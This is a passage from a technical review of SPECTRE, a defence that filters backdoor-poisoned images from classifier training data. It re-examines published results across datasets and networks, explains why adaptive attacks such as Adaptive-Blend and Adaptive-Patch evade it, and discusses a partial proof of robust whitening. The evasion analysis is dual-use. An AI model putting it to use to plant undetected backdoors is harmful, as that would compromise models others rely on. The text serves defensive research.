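In the ResNet-20 study, each attack planted 150 images, which is 0.3% of the training set and about 3% of the target class. SPECTRE deleted only 0.2% of the clean images. Qi and colleagues called it "the strongest latent separation based defense in the literature", meaning the strongest that relies on poisoned and clean images being separated in the network's representations. The spectral signatures defence removed between 54% and 98% of the poisoned images in the same six attacks, but four of the attacks still succeeded more than 40% of the time after retraining.

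These figures slightly overstate how well all the defences would work in practice. The random flips and shifts used in training can change how well a defence works, so Qi and colleagues tested each defence on one network trained with them and one trained without, and reported the better result. A real defender would not know which kind of training to choose.

The 7.7% that remains for Dynamic is probably not a surviving backdoor. In the ResNet-18 study, SPECTRE removed every poisoned image, but the retrained network still put 4.8% of the triggered images in the target class, so this trigger seems to make even a clean network misclassify some images.

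SPECTRE also worked with less poison. Against 50 Blend images, it removed 84% of them, and the attack's success rate fell from 69.7% to 8.7%. An attack with 50 TaCT images succeeded 94% of the time without a defence, and SPECTRE removed all of them. When Qi and colleagues planted 300 images, it removed at least 98.7% of them in each of the five attacks they re-ran. These results support the SPECTRE paper's main claim that the method still works when there is too little poison for the older defences to work.

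Attacks with several triggers were harder to remove, as they had been in Hayase and colleagues' tests. SPECTRE removed only 64% of the poison from an *m*-way attack that used 150 images and separate single-pixel triggers. The attack's success rate still fell from 87.7% to 2.4%, so the 54 or so remaining images were too few for it to work. The spectral signatures defence left 100 of the poisoned images and still cut the rate to 4.7%. SPECTRE did better against an attack that spread four patch triggers over the poisoned images, removing 94.7% of them.

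In the original paper, SPECTRE failed most often when the source and target classes looked alike, such as dogs and cats or airplanes and trucks. The independent tests did not examine this weakness. The ResNet-20 study always used class 0, airplanes, as the target, and most of its attacks used a trigger meant to work on images from any other class. An average over all those source classes can hide a failure on one of them.

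### Why the two studies report such different losses of clean data

False positive rates are much higher in the ResNet-18 study than in the ResNet-20 study, up to 13.3% for SIG and 22.7% for WaNet. Most of the difference arises because Qi and colleagues cleaned half of the classes in the ResNet-18 study and only one in the ResNet-20 study.

Against the SIG attack, which planted 1,000 images, the defence deleted 7,500 images, 6,510 of them clean, and accuracy fell from 93.8% to 89.7%. Cleaning only the target class would have removed 510 clean images, or about 1%.

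The ResNet-18 study also used more poisoned images for attacks whose triggers needed them. SIG and ISSBA poisoned 2% of the training set (1,000 images) and WaNet 5% (2,500 images), while Hayase and colleagues never poisoned more than 500. SPECTRE's detection rates stayed high with these larger amounts of poison, though its rate against WaNet was the lowest of the nine attacks.

Later papers report weaker results for SPECTRE on the same dataset. In the tests for *SCR* (2026), a newer detection method, SPECTRE found 86% of the poison on average on CIFAR-10. It found all of the poison from CL, a clean-label attack, and 99.8% from SIG, but only 54% from WaNet. In *PSBD* (2024), where most attacks poisoned 10% of the training set, it was fairly effective against most of them but deleted a lot of clean data. Both papers and the ResNet-18 study presented rival methods, so the researchers had little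 reason to tune SPECTRE. The ResNet-20 study presented a new attack, so its researchers had reason to run SPECTRE well, because beating a strong defence made their attack look better.

### Larger photographs and traffic signs

Qi and colleagues extended the ResNet-20 study to two more datasets. One was Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, whose photographs they used at 224 by 224 pixels. On Imagenette, SPECTRE removed all the poison from a Blend attack and from a patch attack. The spectral signatures defence removed 21% of the poison from the Blend attack and 70% from the patch attack, and activation clustering removed none from either.

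SPECTRE is listed as deleting 9.9% of the clean Imagenette data in the patch attack, which looks wrong. The attack poisoned 1% of the training set, and SPECTRE deletes 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned, all from one class, so it can remove at most 1.5% of the data. The 9.9% may be a misprint, or the run may have used a different setting.

The results on GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, were much worse. The poison rates in this table are shares of the whole training set.

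| Attack | ResNet-20: poison rate | ResNet-20: removed | ResNet-18: poison rate | ResNet-18: removed | ResNet-18: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 0.5% | 100% | 1% | 98.4% | 100% → 0.2% |
| Blend | 0.3% | 0% | 1% | 98.7% | 98.2% → 14.6% |
| Dynamic | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% | 98.3% | 100% → 1.1% |
| TaCT | 0.3% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 99.8% → 100% |
| Trojan | not tested | not tested | 1% | 100% | 100% → 0.1% |
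| SIG | not tested | not tested | 2% | 39.1% | 52.9% → 35.2% |
| WaNet | not tested | not tested | 5% | 0% | 70.0% → 75.9% |

For every attack except SIG, SPECTRE removed either almost all of the poisoned samples or none of them. The SIG result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27.6 points over three runs. SIG was the only clean-label attack tested on GTSRB in either study, so SPECTRE's perfect record against clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 did not extend to GTSRB.

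### Did SPECTRE clean the wrong class?

Qi and colleagues argue that the failures occur because how well poisoned and clean images separate in the network's representations varies by dataset. They illustrate this with plots of the Blend attack on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

That may be part of the answer, but SPECTRE also scores zero whenever it cleans the wrong class. Qi and colleagues don't report which classes SPECTRE chose, so what follows is inferred from their other figures.

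The best clue comes from the spectral signatures defence, which doesn't choose a class. In the ResNet-20 study, it deleted up to 176 images from every GTSRB class, the same number SPECTRE could delete from its single class. It caught 96.2% of the Dynamic poison, 97.5% of TaCT and 70.9% of Blend, so even its simpler score easily found the Dynamic and TaCT poison in the target class. SPECTRE ranks images in almost the same way when it keeps a single direction, so it should have caught a good share of the poison if it had chosen the right class. Even deleting 176 images at random from a class of 912 clean and 118 poisoned images would catch about 20 of the poisoned ones.

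Dynamic is also the only attack that had the same poison rate on GTSRB in both studies. SPECTRE removed none of its poisoned samples when it cleaned one class and 98.3% when it cleaned the top half of classes. The studies also used different networks, so the difference may not be due only to the number of classes cleaned, but it is what one would expect if the target class ranked second or fifth in the first study rather than first.

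Unequal class sizes could produce this mistake. GTSRB's classes range from 210 images to 2,250. Suppose the step that picks the class used the same rule as the deletions in the ResNet-18 study, which removes a fixed number of images from each class, up to half the class. With 118 poisoned images that number is 176, so SPECTRE would set aside half of a clean class of 210, the 105 most extreme images. If the images follow a normal distribution along one direction, the central half that remains has 14% of the original variance. Measured against that half, the whole class gets a mean QUE score of about 7.

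A poisoned class of average size, with 912 clean images and 118 poisoned ones that lie five standard deviations away, as in the two-axis example, has a mean score of only about 4.9. SPECTRE would therefore clean the small class and leave all the poison in place. At BadNet's higher rate of 0.5%, the poisoned class would score about 7.5, just enough for SPECTRE to choose it. This matches the ResNet-20 study, where BadNet was the only ordinary attack that SPECTRE caught, although the match depends on the assumed five standard deviations and is partly luck.

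The original method should have less of this bias, because it sets aside the same fraction of every class. Some of the zeros may therefore come from the way Qi and colleagues adapted SPECTRE, not from the method Hayase and colleagues described.

The TaCT result is harder to explain, because SPECTRE missed all of the poisoned images even when it cleaned half of the classes. In the same study, the older defences caught nearly all of them, with spectral signatures at 98.7% and activation clustering at 99.5%. The bias towards small classes might be strong enough to explain SPECTRE's failure. With 196 poisoned images the allowance is 294, so every class with fewer than 588 images would lose at least half its images and get an inflated score. About half of GTSRB's classes are that small, which is enough to fill the list.

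None of these explanations fits the published numbers perfectly. In the ResNet-20 study, SPECTRE deleted only about 0.1% of the clean images in the three attacks where it found nothing. Using its whole allowance on clean images would have deleted 0.45%, and deleting half of the smallest class would have removed 0.27%. The ResNet-18 study has a similar gap. Cleaning 21 classes should have removed at least 5% of the clean data in the Dynamic attack, but the reported loss is 3.0%. The code probably deleted images from fewer classes than the description suggests, at least some of the time. This may have happened on CIFAR-10 too, where the false positive rate for ISSBA is 9.3% with a standard deviation of 5.6 points, which is what two runs at 13.3% and one near 1% would give.

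Choosing the wrong class is the most likely cause of SPECTRE's zeros on Dynamic and TaCT in the ResNet-20 study. It is also a plausible cause of the Blend result, though the poison there was also harder to separate. Running SPECTRE on the target class alone would show whether this is right and would take little computation.

### When most of a class is poison

The WaNet zero on GTSRB probably has a different cause, related to how poison rates translate between datasets. Tamang gives the poisoned share of the target class as p/(q + p), where p is the share of the whole dataset that the attacker poisons and q is the share that the target class originally made up. The same p can therefore mean a light attack on CIFAR-10 and an overwhelming one on a dataset with many classes.

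| Target class | p = 0.3% | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any class | 2.9% | 9.1% | 33% | 50% |
| GTSRB, largest class | 5.0% | 15% | 47% | 64% |
| GTSRB, average class | 11% | 30% | 68% | 81% |
| GTSRB, smallest class | 36% | 65% | 90% | 95% |

WaNet used p = 5%, so poison made up about half of the target class if that class was the largest, and a clear majority if it was of average size. SPECTRE's estimator assumes that most images are clean and discards those that differ from the majority. When most are poisoned, it is likely to estimate the poison's spread instead, which makes the clean traffic signs look like outliers. The spectral signatures defence did no better than chance here, removing about half of the clean images and 54% of the poison.

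SIG on GTSRB had a similar problem. A clean-label attacker can poison only images that already belong to the target class. 2% of GTSRB is 784 images, which is 35% of the largest class and a larger share of every other class.

This also helps explain the results in *PSBD*, where SPECTRE failed completely on GTSRB and every older method failed in most attacks on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. Most of these attacks poisoned 10% of the data, so poison made up about four-fifths of a target class of average size in GTSRB and 95% of one in Tiny ImageNet. SPECTRE's fair results on CIFAR-10 at this rate are less impressive than they seem, because half of the target class was poison. Deleting 1.5 times as many images as the attacker planted would remove about three-quarters of the class, and so about three-quarters of the poison even if the images were chosen at random.

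An attacker who wants to stay hidden has no reason to use this much poison, so these failures are little evidence of how well SPECTRE serves its main purpose. They do matter for interpreting comparison tables, because many papers use the same poison rate for every dataset. SPECTRE's average of 66% on Tiny ImageNet in the *SCR* tests is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the target class was poisoned.

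Small classes are difficult for SPECTRE even when few of their images are poisoned. With 50 directions, the sampling error in the covariance estimate rises from about 0.7 for 5,000 images to about 3.5 for 210. The defender would have to keep far fewer directions for such a class, and might drop the one that reveals the poison.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, studied unequal class sizes, but their comparison on handwritten digits did not include SPECTRE. They shrank nine of the ten digit classes and had the attacker relabel images from the small classes as the large one. When the large class was twice the size of the others, activation clustering detected 61.8% of the poisoned images. At 100 times the size it detected 31.5%, and at 200 times it detected 0.1%. The detection rates of two newer methods also fell to almost zero at 200 times. The attack became stronger as the classes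 became more unequal, because a network trained on such data is already biased towards the largest class.

Lin and colleagues argue that these defences suffer because they depend on statistics of whole classes, which are noisy when a class is small and dominated by the largest classes when the defence pools them. SPECTRE uses class statistics both to estimate the covariance and to identify the target class, so it would probably suffer too. A large target class would also dilute the poison, though SPECTRE was designed for that situation. Medical data can be far more lopsided than GTSRB. Lin and colleagues mention diagnosis datasets in which healthy cases outnumber cancers by more than 1,000 to 1.

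### Distilled datasets

One test did restrict SPECTRE to the target class, but it used very unusual data, a distilled training set. Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images, so that a network trained on them performs nearly as well as one trained on the original. CIFAR-10, for example, shrinks from 50,000 images to 100. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) considers a malicious company that offers distillation as a service. The paper's attack, DOORPING, keeps adjusting the trigger during distillation so that the synthetic images retain it. When an input contained the trigger, networks trained on these images assigned it to the attacker's chosen class almost every time.

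Liu and colleagues measured how often SPECTRE correctly classified distilled images from the target class as poisoned or clean. They used equal numbers of each, so guessing would give 50%. They tried two distillation methods, DD and DC, each with two network architectures.

| Dataset | AlexNet, DD | AlexNet, DC | ConvNet, DD | ConvNet, DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 60% | 60% | 90% | 50% |
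| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 20% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 50% | 100% | 70% |

SPECTRE separated clean from poisoned images perfectly for house numbers distilled with DD. In half of the 16 settings it did no better than guessing. For STL-10 it never beat 50%, and the 20% result suggests that it ranked the clean images as more suspicious than the poisoned ones.

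Liu and colleagues fairly conclude that SPECTRE is not a reliable defence against their attack, but their test is much weaker evidence of how it performs in its intended setting. Half of the images were poisoned, and the accuracies are all multiples of ten, which suggests ten or twenty images per test. No estimator can recover the spread of clean data in dozens of dimensions from so few points. The attacker also controlled the process that made the images, which goes beyond SPECTRE's threat model.

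## Does SPECTRE work against attacks designed to evade it?

SPECTRE does not work reliably against attacks designed to evade it. Some attackers design their poisoned examples so that the network represents them much like clean ones, which removes the difference SPECTRE uses to detect them. Qi and colleagues tested SPECTRE against two such attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, in two studies and got opposite results on CIFAR-10. Both attacks beat SPECTRE in the ResNet-20 study, presented at ICLR 2023, but SPECTRE stopped both in the ResNet-18 study, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium the same year. On GTSRB, SPECTRE failed in both studies.

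Qi and colleagues aimed their attacks at defences that rely on separated representations in general, not at SPECTRE in particular. An attacker who targeted only SPECTRE might do better, so these results are not a worst case.

### Two attacks that got through

In the ResNet-20 study, each adaptive attack planted 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the same number as the ordinary attacks, from which SPECTRE had removed at least 96% of the poison. SPECTRE removed 6.9% of the Adaptive-Blend poison, about 10 of the 150 images, and none of the Adaptive-Patch poison. After retraining, Adaptive-Blend still succeeded 69.0% of the time, compared with 76.5% with no defence, and Adaptive-Patch succeeded 94.8% of the time, compared with 97.5%.

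Qi and colleagues then tried two other datasets and two other networks, and SPECTRE removed nothing in any of them:

| Dataset and network | Adaptive-Blend: success, no defence | Adaptive-Blend: removed by SPECTRE | Adaptive-Patch: success, no defence | Adaptive-Patch: removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 97.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 74.0% | 0% | 63.6% | 0% |
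| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 | 72.2% | 0% | 96.4% | 0% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-20 | 82.2% | 0% | 63.1% | 0% |
| Imagenette, ResNet-20 | 60.8% | 0% | 85.7% | 0% |

Qi and colleagues also measured the separation between poisoned and clean images using the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups are further apart. On CIFAR-10, the six ordinary attacks scored between 0.26 and 0.47, while Adaptive-Blend scored 0.11 and Adaptive-Patch 0.09. A classifier given labels showing which images were poisoned could still find some difference between the groups, and the researchers say that making the two indistinguishable by poisoning alone remains an open problem.

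SPECTRE caught no Adaptive-Patch images in three runs on CIFAR-10, while random deletions from the target class would have caught about 20 in total. Either the poisoned images looked more typical than real clean ones or SPECTRE was searching the wrong class, as it may also have done with the ordinary attacks on GTSRB.

The spectral signatures defence, which cleans every class, again helps to decide between these explanations. On VGG-16 it removed 59.3% of the Adaptive-Blend images and 53.3% of the Adaptive-Patch images. Since the poison stood out even on this simpler score, SPECTRE almost certainly cleaned the wrong class there. It probably did the same on GTSRB, where spectral signatures removed 43.0% and 74.4%. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, spectral signatures removed 13.3% and 10.0%, two or three times what chance would give. On MobileNet-V2 it did no better than chance, so the attacks may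 really have hidden the poison there.

These comparisons are a little loose. The study reports each defence's better result from two kinds of training, so the figures for the two defences may come from different networks. But where SPECTRE's reported result is zero, it found nothing with either kind of training.

The two-axis example shows how SPECTRE can choose the wrong class even when its ranking of points would still catch much of the poison. Suppose the 125 poisoned points sit only two clean standard deviations from the clean ones instead of five. SPECTRE's top 188 points in that class would still include about 42% of the poison. But the class's mean QUE score would be about 1.27, and a clean class can score as much as 1.25. Ordinary differences between classes could easily exceed that gap, and SPECTRE would then filter a different class and remove none of the poison.

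### The same attacks on a larger network

In the ResNet-18 study, SPECTRE removed 90.2% of the Adaptive-Blend images and 77.8% of the Adaptive-Patch images from CIFAR-10. After retraining, Adaptive-Blend's success rate fell from 84.8% to 3.9%, and Adaptive-Patch's fell from 100% to 1.1%. About 33 Adaptive-Patch images remained after filtering, too few to keep the backdoor working.

SPECTRE removed 2.0% of the clean images, the same share as for ordinary attacks of this size in that study. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points for Adaptive-Blend and 0.6 points for Adaptive-Patch.

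On GTSRB, SPECTRE again removed none of the poison. Adaptive-Blend's success rate was 93.9% before the defence and 93.4% after it, and Adaptive-Patch's was 53.4% before and 52.8% after. In the same tests, spectral signatures removed 43.4% of the Adaptive-Blend poison and 64.7% of the Adaptive-Patch poison. As with TaCT, SPECTRE probably never cleaned the target class, even though it was allowed to clean half of the classes.

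### What changed between the two studies

The studies differ in several ways at once. The table sets them beside a 2026 rerun of Adaptive-Blend in the tests for *SCR*.

| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 study | ResNet-18 study | *SCR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network parameters | 270,000 | 11.2 million | ResNet-18, similar size |
| Classes cleaned | 1, chosen by SPECTRE | 5, chosen by SPECTRE | 1, the true target |
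| Poisoned images | 150 | 150 | 500 |
| Training runs | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Adaptive-Blend removed | 6.9% | 90.2% | 83.4% |
| Adaptive-Patch removed | 0% | 77.8% | not tested |

Qi and colleagues think the network is the more likely explanation. They plotted the representations of Adaptive-Blend images on both networks and found that poisoned and clean images separated much more clearly on ResNet-18. Results for spectral signatures, which followed the same procedure on CIFAR-10 in both studies, give this explanation some support. The method's detection rate for Adaptive-Blend rose from 13.3% on ResNet-20 to 51.6% on ResNet-18, although the second figure has a standard deviation of 30 points. For Adaptive-Patch, however, its rate fell from 10.0% to 1.1%, so the larger network did not make that attack easier for every method to find.

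VGG-16 and MobileNet-V2 are also much larger than ResNet-20, and SPECTRE found no poisoned samples on either. This would be evidence against network size as the explanation if SPECTRE had cleaned the target class in those tests, but it probably didn't on VGG-16.

The number of classes cleaned could explain much of the change. A defender who picks five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes at random includes the target half the time, and SPECTRE's ranking should do better than chance. Detection rates in the ResNet-18 study varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 2.3 and 0.8 points, so the target class must have been among the five every time. Qi and colleagues do not report whether it ever ranked first. If it did, cleaning only one class would have worked just as well.

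On CIFAR-10, both studies planted 150 mislabelled images per attack, so the amount of poison cannot explain the results. On GTSRB, the ResNet-20 study used poisoning rates of 0.3% for Adaptive-Blend and 0.5% for Adaptive-Patch, and the ResNet-18 study lists these rates the other way round. Another attack setting is also swapped between the two lists, on both datasets, which looks like a misprint. If the swap was real, the ResNet-20 results suggest that it made Adaptive-Blend harder to detect, so SPECTRE improved in spite of it. For Adaptive-Patch, the swap could account for some of the improvement.

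Cleaning more classes and using a larger network each probably helped SPECTRE, but how much each contributed is unknown. Two unreported measurements would settle most of the question: SPECTRE's detection rate on ResNet-20 when it cleans the target class, and its rate on ResNet-18 when it cleans only its first choice. Both could use the networks that Qi and colleagues had already trained.

If the network matters, the defender has some control over the outcome by choosing which one to filter the dataset with, and Qi and colleagues recommend treating that choice as part of the defence. But the usual threat model allows for an attacker who also knows the network, and nobody in these studies tuned the attacks to ResNet-18.

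### A rerun with the target class given

The tests for *SCR* gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images, so it did not have to identify the class. They include only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time without a defence. The detection and false positive rates imply that SPECTRE deleted exactly as many images as were poisoned, instead of the usual 1.5 times as many.

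Deleting that many examples at random from the target class would remove, on average, a share of the poison equal to the poison's share of the class. The table gives this chance level in brackets, calculated from the poison rates and class sizes.

| Dataset | Adaptive-Blend | Ordinary Blend | TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.4% (9%) | 99.8% (9%) | 91.8% (17%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.2% (50%) | 20.2% (50%) | 85.2% (33%) |
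| Tiny ImageNet | 56.0% (38%) | 50.8% (67%) | 89.0% (29%) |

On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE found most of the Adaptive-Blend images, and deleting more images would probably have caught some of the 83 it missed. This shows that its ranking works against Adaptive-Blend on ResNet-18, but not that SPECTRE would have picked the right class by itself. The attack also used 500 poisoned images, which may have been easier to find than 150 would have been.

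The 17.2% on CIFAR-100 probably doesn't show that the attack evaded SPECTRE. Ordinary Blend did almost as well, and poison made up about half of the target class in both attacks. SPECTRE did worse than chance, as it would if its estimator treated the poisoned images as the normal ones. On Tiny ImageNet, where Adaptive-Blend's poison made up 38% of the class, SPECTRE beat chance only modestly, which could be due to either the attack or the large share of poison.

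Results are clearer for TaCT, which Qi and colleagues also class as an adaptive attack because it weakens the separation between poisoned and clean images. In both of their studies, SPECTRE found none of the TaCT poison on GTSRB when it had to choose the class itself. When given the correct class, it found at least 85% of the poison on all three datasets, including the two with many classes. This fits the explanation that SPECTRE missed the poison on GTSRB because it chose the wrong class.

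Adaptive-Blend was also among the GTSRB attacks that SPECTRE missed in the tests for *PSBD*. The attack poisoned 1% of the training set, equal to about 30% of an average class, so the failure is hard to attribute to the attack's design alone.

### What evasion costs the attacker

Planting fewer poisoned images is not enough to evade SPECTRE. It still caught most of them in the ordinary Blend and TaCT attacks when there were only 50. Qi and colleagues also added one element of Adaptive-Patch's design to TaCT and planted 50, 100 or 150 images, and SPECTRE removed between 90.0% and 99.3% of the poisoned images.

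The adaptive attacks have their own trouble with small numbers:

| Poisoned images | Adaptive-Blend: success, no defence | Adaptive-Blend: removed by SPECTRE | Adaptive-Patch: success, no defence | Adaptive-Patch: removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.1% | 2.0% | 75.1% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 58.2% | 0% | 83.0% | 0% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 97.5% | 0% |

Adaptive-Blend with 50 images evades SPECTRE but rarely works. Adaptive-Patch is more worrying because it succeeded three times in four with 50 images, and SPECTRE found about 3 of the 50.

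Planting many more images also has a drawback. When Qi and colleagues raised the number towards 1,000, both attacks became much easier to detect, because the network learns a strong signal for a trigger that it sees often enough. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, the attacks therefore worked best in a middle range of roughly one or two hundred images.

Hiding the poison can also weaken the backdoor. With 150 images, the ordinary Blend attack succeeded 89.0% of the time, compared with 76.5% for Adaptive-Blend. When Qi and colleagues made Adaptive-Blend hide its poison more strongly, SPECTRE's detection rate fell from 67.3% to zero, but the attack's success rate without a defence also fell, from 89.0% to 56.5%. An adapted version of the *m*-way attack showed a similar trade-off. Without a defence, it succeeded 73.8% of the time, about 14 points less than the original, but SPECTRE removed only 10.0%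 of its poison. The adapted attack still succeeded 62.5% of the time after retraining, whereas SPECTRE had stopped the original.

Adaptive-Patch's adaptation barely weakened the attack. It succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 100% for a version with the same triggers but without the adaptation. SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison from the plain version but none from the adapted one. Defenders therefore can't assume that an attack adapted to evade detection will be weaker.

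Other researchers have had trouble getting these attacks to work consistently. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, trained ResNet-18 networks on four datasets and measured the success of ten attacks. With 0.3% of the training set poisoned, Adaptive-Patch succeeded 92.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 but at most 3% of the time on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette. With 5% poisoned, its success on CIFAR-10 dropped to 30.1%. Adaptive-Blend was steadier, succeeding 54.4% to 87.9% of the time across the four datasets with 0.3% poisoned. Plain patch triggers succeeded at least 86.7% of the time in all of these settings.

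When the adaptive attacks succeed, their poison is hard to see in the network's representations. Tajalli and colleagues ranked attacks by this visibility, and Adaptive-Patch was the least visible. It was still the least visible after they excluded every setting in which an attack succeeded less than 80% of the time, though only one Adaptive-Patch result remained. They also compared measures of each attack's visibility with how well it evaded ten defences, including SPECTRE, after adjusting for the dataset and the attack's initial success. For detectors of SPECTRE's type, evasion was most closely related to visibility in the representations, but no single measure predicted evasion of all ten defences.

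## Is there a proof that robust whitening removes backdoors?

There is only a partial proof. A 2022 theorem shows that filtering after robust whitening can reduce the poisoned share of a class to almost zero. But its assumptions do not hold for SPECTRE on CIFAR-10, and it does not cover what a network learns from ordinary retraining on the filtered data.

Hayase and colleagues proved nothing about the full method in 2021. Their only theorem is the guarantee for the robust estimator, which they took from Diakonikolas and colleagues, and they supported the other steps with experiments. Hayase and Oh, with Shuaiqi Wang and Giulia Fanti of Carnegie Mellon University, gave the first proof to include the whitening and the filtering in *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*. In federated learning, a central server trains a model on many users' data without collecting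 the data. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2023) published the final version as *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training*.

### What the theorem assumes and guarantees

The theorem concerns the points in one class, which the defender already knows to be the target. A share π of them are poisoned. The clean points are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c, and the poisoned points are draws from a second Gaussian with mean μ_p and covariance Σ_p. There are three further conditions:

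1. The poisoned points vary less than the clean ones in every direction. Formally, ‖Σ_c^(−1/2) Σ_p Σ_c^(−1/2)‖ ≤ ξ < 1, so the poison's variance along any line is at most ξ times the clean variance.
2. The means are far enough apart. The distance is ρ = ‖Σ_c^(−1/2)(μ_p − μ_c)‖, the shift measured in clean standard deviations, and it must be at least c_m·√(log(1/π) + ξ).
3. The share π is below some constant, and there are at least on the order of d²/π³ points in d dimensions, times logarithmic factors.

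Here m is any positive whole number. Under these conditions, with probability 9/10, the poisoned share of the points that survive the filter is at most c′_m·π^m. The constants c_m and c′_m depend only on m, and the paper doesn't give their values. If c′_m were 1, a class of about 5,000 images with 2.4% poison would have about 3 poisoned images left for m = 2 and probably none for m = 3.

The separation condition tightens only slightly as the poison gets rarer, which is the main advance over the 2018 lemma of Tran and colleagues. After whitening, that lemma requires a distance of about 16 when 125 images in the class are poisoned, and about 31 when only 31 images are. For the same attacks, the term √(log(1/π) + ξ) in the new condition rises only from about 2.1 to 2.4. Part of the gain comes from assuming Gaussian data.

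It is hard to prove that a defence works without assuming something about the poison. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) describes earlier work on federated backdoors which showed, within its own framework, that detecting backdoors is computationally intractable. A fast method can therefore be guaranteed to work only against some kinds of attack.

### How the proof works

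The proof follows the poison's shift through the whitening:

1. The robust estimator returns a covariance that differs from the clean one by an error of order π log(1/π).
2. After whitening with that estimate, the covariance of all the points is close to (1 − π)I + πΣ̃_p + π(1 − π)Δ̃Δ̃ᵀ, where Δ̃ is the whitened shift between the two means and Σ̃_p is the whitened covariance of the poison.
3. The last term adds about πρ² to the variance along the shift. The poison's own spread and the estimation error add at most about π(log(1/π) + ξ) in any direction. Both quantities are proportional to π, so π cancels, and the shift dominates once ρ² is well above log(1/π) + ξ.
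4. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far a small error can rotate a matrix's main direction. It implies that the direction of greatest variance, v, lies close to the line between the clean and poisoned means.
5. The filter deletes 1.5π of the points, of which at most π are poisoned. It therefore cuts off between 0.5π and 1.5π of the clean points, and on a bell curve that puts the cut-off at roughly √log(1/π) standard deviations, up to a constant.
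6. The poisoned points are centred at least ρ/2 along v, with standard deviation at most about √ξ. Only the lower tail of their distribution falls below the cut-off, and a larger separation shrinks that tail to any chosen power of π.

In the two-axis example, the cut-off is near 2.5 and the poisoned points are centred at 5, so about 0.6% of them survive. The poisoned share of the class falls from 2.4% to about 0.02%. The poisoned points vary exactly as much as the clean data (ξ = 1), which puts the example just outside the theorem, so the method can evidently work in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

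One step of the proof assumes an estimate of the clean mean with error of order π/d, which is better than the robust estimator is known to achieve. The estimator's known error is of order π√log(1/π). This is small compared with the cut-off, so the argument should still hold with that error.

The proof also covers only the α = ∞ version of the QUE score, which scores points along the single top direction. SPECTRE uses α = 4, which spreads the weight over several directions, and the theorem does not explain why this is better.

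### Why the two shortcuts can fail

Wang and colleagues also constructed an example that satisfies the theorem's distributional assumptions but defeats the filter if the defender skips whitening or whitens with the ordinary covariance. The clean points form a flat disc in many dimensions, with variance σ² in every direction except one, u, where the disc is very thin. All the poisoned points sit at a single spot, a distance a from the disc's centre along u. If the disc is thin enough, a is many times the clean points' standard deviation in that direction.

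Without whitening, the directions of greatest variance lie in the plane of the disc. Projected onto any of them, the poisoned points land at the centre, so they get the lowest scores and the filter deletes only clean points. With 125 poisoned points among 5,125, the poisoned share of the class rises from 2.44% to 2.53%. (The paper makes the disc wider without making it proportionally thinner, which would eventually break the separation condition. The example works if the thickness along u stays fixed while the width grows.)

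Ordinary whitening gives the whole cloud, poison included, variance 1 in every direction, so the computed top direction is effectively random. In d dimensions, a random direction typically has an inner product of about 1/√d with u. (The paper gives a bound of 2/d, which fits the square of the inner product.) Suppose d is 50 and the poison is five clean standard deviations out along u. After ordinary whitening, the poisoned points are about 3.9 units from the centre, but only about 0.55 along a typical direction, far short of the cut-off near 2.1. This effect depends on having many dimensions. In two dimensions, the poisoned points would fall past the cut-off along a random direction about 64% of the time.

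Ordinary whitening would still fail here if points were scored by squared length. The poisoned points have no spread of their own, so their squared length is about 15, while clean points average about 50 and would look more suspicious. With robust whitening and α = 4, the poisoned points score about 14 and the clean ones about 1.

The example rules out a theorem of the same form for either shortcut, but it does not show how often the shortcuts fail in practice. In Hayase and colleagues' comparison on real data, ordinary whitening still caught most of the poisoned samples.

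### How far real data are from the assumptions

The clearest gap is the sample size. The proof requires on the order of d²/π³ examples, which is 160 million with 50 dimensions and 2.5% poison. That is 40 times what the estimator's own theorem requires, and a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 clean images. The proof also does not cover the projection from 4,096 dimensions to 50. The requirement rises to about a trillion examples without the projection, and the separation condition fails whenever the projection discards the poison's direction.

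Whether clean representations look Gaussian seems to depend on the network. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) tested this in order to detect inputs unlike the training data. Gaussian representations would have lengths clustered tightly around a typical value. This was roughly true in one vision transformer, but another image network, SwinV2-B, produced heavy tails. The test is weaker evidence than the heavy tails that Hayase and colleagues found within single classes, because it fitted one covariance to all classes, whereas SPECTRE fits one to each class.

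The condition that the poison varies less than the clean data gets little attention in the paper, but it excludes some attacks that SPECTRE handles. In the single-pixel attack with 500 images, for example, the poison varied widely in many directions after whitening. Attacks with several triggers can also break the assumption that the poison follows one Gaussian, because their poisoned points may form several clusters.

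The attacker has most influence over the separation between poisoned and clean representations. An attacker can choose images whose representations fall close to the clean ones, and the theorem gives no guarantee below the required distance. Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch reduce the separation in this way. The theorem also assumes that the target class is known, so it does not cover cases where the defence cleans the wrong class.

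### From less poison to no backdoor

Removing most of the poison does not by itself prove that the retrained network has no backdoor. To show that, Wang and colleagues add a corollary of earlier work on early stopping, which means ending training before the network fits every example.

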